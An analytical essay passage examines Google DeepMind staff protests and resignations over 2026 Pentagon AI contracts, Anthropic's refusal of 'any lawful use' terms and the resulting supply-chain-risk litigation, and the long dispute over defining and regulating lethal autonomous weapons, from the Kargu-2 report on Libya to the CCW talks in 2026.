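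Maven gave staff a particular project to examine and object to, whereas Google sells Gemini as a general model and the Pentagon later decides in secret what to do with it. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the deal, made this point in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Google had reviewed the drone-swarm contest before withdrawing from it, but under the new contract the government has no reason to tell Google when it uses Gemini to plan an attack, so Google may have nothing to review. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune was less worried about the near future, because models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone, but was concerned about the precedent for more capable systems.

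More than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse classified work, according to Common Dreams. The letter later had about a thousand signatures. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it was proud to work with the military.

Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune why staff had less power this time. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and managers thought AI might replace some engineers anyway. Google had also closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff would have used to organise. The anonymous researcher said Google never clearly announced the deal, so many colleagues didn't know about it.

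Google's competitors probably mattered at least as much. On 1 May, the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, in agreements on classified networks, as EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With that many suppliers, the Pentagon could do without any one of them. And after what had happened to Anthropic that spring, Google's managers could argue that refusing was dangerous. But the comparison with 2018 is imperfect because the 2026 protest also drew only about a quarter as many signatures, and nobody knows what Google would have done if 4,000 people had signed again.

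Turner thought Google could ignore signatures from a hundred ordinary engineers but would have to listen to a few people it could hardly replace, so he focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for such limits, which would have required human control over each attack but exempted defences against missiles. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, and Turner never heard what they thought of it. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in court but stayed at Google after the deal. Turner is describing his own campaign, and readers cannot check his account of private conversations.

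His essay also contains evidence that the Maven protest had a lasting effect. He quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they feared it might back out again. Eight years later, the protest still made Google a less attractive supplier to these officials, though it did not prevent the deal.

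Employees have continued to leave Google. A director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. In October, DeepMind researchers Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that they had resigned over its military work. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes their interviews at length. Kirsch said Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and protects employees who raise concerns. One DeepMind employee expected early-career newcomers to replace those who left.

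### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did what Google's staff had wanted from Google and kept a limit when the Pentagon told the company to drop it. Anthropic was already selling Claude for national security work. It had loosened its terms for such customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling.

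In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and said the deal protected the same limits as Anthropic's, though some analysts found large loopholes in it. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

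The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier's contract ruling out lawful operations, since legislators and courts decide what an army may do. That is a reason to buy from another company, but not to label Anthropic a security risk. Hegseth at first went further and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

The courts have split on this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down Hegseth's instruction to contractors, along with a designation under one statute. FedScoop reported in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) that she doubted the security concerns were sincere, partly because the government was itself using Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic separately challenged a designation under another statute and lost on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States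 Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's limit is much narrower than the one Google's staff asked for in 2018. It would not have ruled out Maven, where analysts reviewed the labels and the drones were not watching Americans. Anthropic still lost its place in the Pentagon's classified work because of it. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all of that work to other companies' models by October, according to Brandi Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

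## Whether killer robots can be defined and banned

Anthropic and the signatories of the 2018 pledge both refused to support lethal autonomous weapons. Such a refusal is useful only if people can recognise these weapons. In spring 2021, two paragraphs in a UN report on Libya showed how hard that is.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

New Scientist read the UN report and ran a cautious headline saying that drones "may have" attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time. Other outlets dropped the caution, and one announced that a drone had attacked soldiers "all on its own". On 3 June 2021 Vincent went back to the document in The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*

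The document was a 548-page account of the civil war by a UN panel of experts. In March 2020 forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

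That last sentence describes what the weapons could do. The panel did not say that any Kargu-2 attacked with its radio link cut, or that one killed anybody. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and "remotely engaged", if the panel meant it literally, suggests that a person was operating the weapon.

The evidence of deaths is even weaker than Vincent reported. He wrote that, according to the panel, Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the fuller text that Rešlová reprints, the panel used that phrase about Haftar's Pantsir surface-to-air missile systems, which it had just mentioned. The error is small, since missile systems have crews, but it makes the passage sound more like a record of dead soldiers than it is.

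Vincent asked two specialists whether software had chosen the targets. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at the Schar School of Policy and Government, thought the report "heavily implies" that it had. His reading has some support. An army has little reason to set up drones to work offline unless it expects to use them that way. The manufacturer, STM, also advertises on-board machine learning that can act against a "vehicle, person etc.", and its demonstration video appears to show the drone picking out a mannequin.

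Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same battle, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. His reading is safer, because a sales brochure is poor evidence of what happened in Libya, and the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" reads more like a description of the product than of an attack.

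Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that anything was new except the UN calling loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons. Armies had been using these munitions for some time, notably in Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Why the label is so slippery

Vincent provisionally defined a killer robot as a machine that targets combatants without human oversight. Both the Harpy, which finds radars and dives onto them unaided, and the land mine fit this description. By this definition, killer robots are older than computers, and it is much too late for a campaign to prevent their arrival.

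The Verge's own coverage has not applied the label consistently. In May 2014, *What happened at the UN killer robot debate* reported that no self-guided killer robot had reached the battlefield. In April 2018, a caption in the site's interview with Paul Scharre listed the Harpy, a weapon from the 1980s, among the few fully autonomous weapons already deployed. In 2021, Vincent said that whether the Harpy qualifies depends on who you ask. McDonald explained that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades.

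Limiting the definition to intelligent machines doesn't work because, as Scharre had explained to The Verge, autonomy is the freedom to perform some task, which is separate from intelligence. The useful question is which task a person has handed over. A land mine has complete freedom to kill but no intelligence, while a drone with superb vision has no freedom to kill if a pilot must approve each shot. Scharre added that when officers say they want "full autonomy", they usually mean a robot that can get from one place to another by itself, which is no threat to anyone.

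Still, AI does change something, as the Red Cross's idea of a target profile helps to show. The mine's profile is a weight on a plate, and the Harpy's is a radar signal. As Kallenborn put it, a child walking down the street is not going to have a high-powered radar in their backpack, so the Harpy's profile is crude but mostly picks out the right targets.

A machine-vision weapon identifies soldiers by appearance, comparing the camera image with what its software has learned from example pictures. Appearance may not show whether a soldier is surrendering, which was one of Christof Heyns's worries. In 2021, Kallenborn called such systems brittle, citing research in which changing a single pixel led the software to a completely different conclusion. Machine vision has improved since then, so that example may be outdated, but even accurate software can target many civilians when they far outnumber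 fighters. If it classifies 99 people in 100 correctly and searches a district with 990 civilians and 10 fighters, it will flag nearly all the fighters and about 10 civilians, so about half its targets will be civilians.

Kallenborn's other point is a more serious problem for a ban. Autonomy is "a matter of programming", he said, and a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one under manual control. The wreckage might not reveal which it was either. The best evidence would be the drone's software and records, which the attacker controls. The rifle-carrying robot dog that The Verge covered four months later poses the same problem, since a photograph cannot show whether a person or a program decides when to fire.

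### Regulating what the weapon does

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who is affiliated with a group campaigning for robot arms control, told Vincent that the argument over definitions was "slippery and political". She wanted people to ask what a system does and how it does it. Under this approach, governments could decide where the Harpy may be used without first agreeing on whether it is a "killer robot".

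The Red Cross had a proposal of this kind ready two months later. In the August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, it asked governments for binding rules in three parts:

- A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- A ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly.
- Limits on all the others, covering the type of target, how long and how widely the weapon may operate, and whether civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

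These rules sort Vincent's cases much better than his makeshift definition. They would forbid a mine that explodes when a person steps on it. They would permit the Harpy, because the air-defence radars it targets are military objects by nature, although someone would have to decide whether nine hours of searching over a large area is too much. They would let a supervised missile defence stay in service but forbid the Kargu-2 as STM advertises it, because its list of targets includes people.

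The hard cases are now those that blur the line between people and objects. An army truck is an object, but it has a driver, and the convoys in Libya were presumably full of soldiers. STM could also sell a version that recognises only vehicles, and a buyer could later install software that recognises people. The second ban would also rule out Heyns's robot that can "shoot second", even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The Red Cross accepts that drawback because it thinks software should not replace a human decision about life and death, especially when the target is a person.

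In 2021 the Red Cross could argue that its proposed rules would require little change from armies. Armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and away from civilians, and the rules would have made those limits law. But the Red Cross also warned that armies wanted to use the weapons against more kinds of target, for longer and in cities. The rules would be harder to agree on once armies had started doing so.

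### Scharre's forecast

When The Verge asked in April 2018 whether a treaty was likely, Scharre said of the CCW, "It's not going to happen," first because of its consensus rule. He also saw no core group of Western democracies pushing for a treaty, as Canada and Norway had done for earlier ones. Campaigners against land mines and cluster munitions could point to people those weapons had killed and maimed, whereas the threat from autonomous weapons was still "very theoretical". Even if the US and China signed an agreement, neither could check that the other was obeying it.

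These reasons are not equally strong. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995 despite the lack of victims, before any army had used them widely, and that ban has no inspection system. But few generals badly wanted blinding lasers, whereas they do want drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. Scharre said American interest in autonomy came largely from the weakness of those links.

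To people like Scharre, verification seems the hardest problem to solve, and Kallenborn's point about programming explains why. Inspectors can count land mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them, but they can't find out what software will do next week by counting the quadcopters that run it.

Campaigners reply that a treaty does not have to come from the CCW. When governments could not agree there to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, the willing ones negotiated separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008. Opponents could stay out of those treaties but could not veto them. Scharre recognised this pattern. He thought the movement against autonomous weapons had not reached that stage, but wondered whether Austria's recent decision to call for a ban might change that.

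States that have the weapons can refuse to join a separate treaty. By October 2025, 74 states had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, but none of them had nuclear weapons. The mine ban has done better because many armies that owned mines gave them up, but when the Assembly voted to promote that treaty in December 2025, several countries in it were reportedly planning to leave. And no treaty between governments would do much about groups like the Islamic State, which Scharre noted had already built armed drones from shop-bought parts.

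### What governments have done since

When 87 countries held the first UN meeting on the subject in May 2014, five states wanted a ban. By 2018 between 26 and 30 did, depending on the month and on whether one counts China, which said in April that it wanted some form of ban. Support was growing but was still far from the unanimity that the CCW requires.

The General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has been much more receptive. On 2 December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The resolution led to talks in New York in May 2025, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* described as the first on the subject to include all states. The CCW has only 128 members, so this was some governments'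 first chance to take part.

The 166 votes were for more discussion, not for a ban. The next year's resolution asked the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", which is far short of a prohibition. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, according to the United Nations. The US, Russia and Israel voted against it, and China abstained. In 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in the Assembly is very broad but has stopped growing, and it does not include several of the countries most able to build the weapons.

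Pressure on the CCW rose through 2026, the year UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set as the deadline for starting negotiations. In August the UN and the Red Cross jointly called for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Then, on 5 September, all 128 members of the CCW agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News. The director of Stop Killer Robots accused the US, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Five years earlier, in 2021, Vincent had written that "no one can agree on what a killer robot is", and that if the world waited for agreement the weapons would long since have become normal.

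Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the CCW's review conference in Geneva to open negotiations on binding rules, but it ended on 21 November without a treaty. Delegates promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, the Associated Press reported (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted by the Associated Press also blamed the US. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

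Scharre's forecast about the CCW has therefore held for more than eight years, mainly for the first reason he gave. The definition turned out to be the easier problem. After years of arguing over what a killer robot was, governments agreed on a text, but some still did not want a binding rule. One of Scharre's other reasons has weakened, because several Western democracies are now among a group of states prepared to lead. If these states give up on consensus, they could negotiate a separate treaty, as an earlier group did with mines, but probably without the US or Russia.

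### Whether it has happened yet

By late 2026 journalists were writing about autonomous weapons as already in use, but their accounts differed. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) described a "growing deployment" of them, chiefly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. AFP stated as fact that countries were already using weapons "capable of selecting targets and using force against them without human intervention". The Associated Press was more careful, attributing to activists the claim that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in "some select instances". It added that there had been no widespread rollout.

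Much of this disagreement comes from the long-standing difficulty of defining "killer robot". AFP's sentence would have been true in the 1990s, because the Harpy could do everything it describes. Like the UN panel's sentence about Libya, it also describes what a weapon can do, and an army can use such a weapon with a pilot in charge. In the wars Deen lists, people fly many of the drones by remote control.

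Some drones used in Ukraine are now close to being autonomous weapons. Both sides jam radio links heavily, so some drones carry software for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks onto it, and the drone carries on even if the signal dies. Because a person has chosen the target, this is not a lethal autonomous weapon in the usual sense. But the drone already has a camera, a program that recognises vehicles and permission to strike without a link, so making it select its own targets would mainly require a change to the software.

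The claim that autonomous attacks have taken place is therefore quite plausible, and more so than it was in 2021, but it is still unproven. Neither AFP nor the Associated Press gave the place and date of an attack in which a machine selected the people it struck. An army that had carried out such an attack would have little reason to publish the drone's records, and without them investigators would be in much the same position as the UN panel was in Libya.
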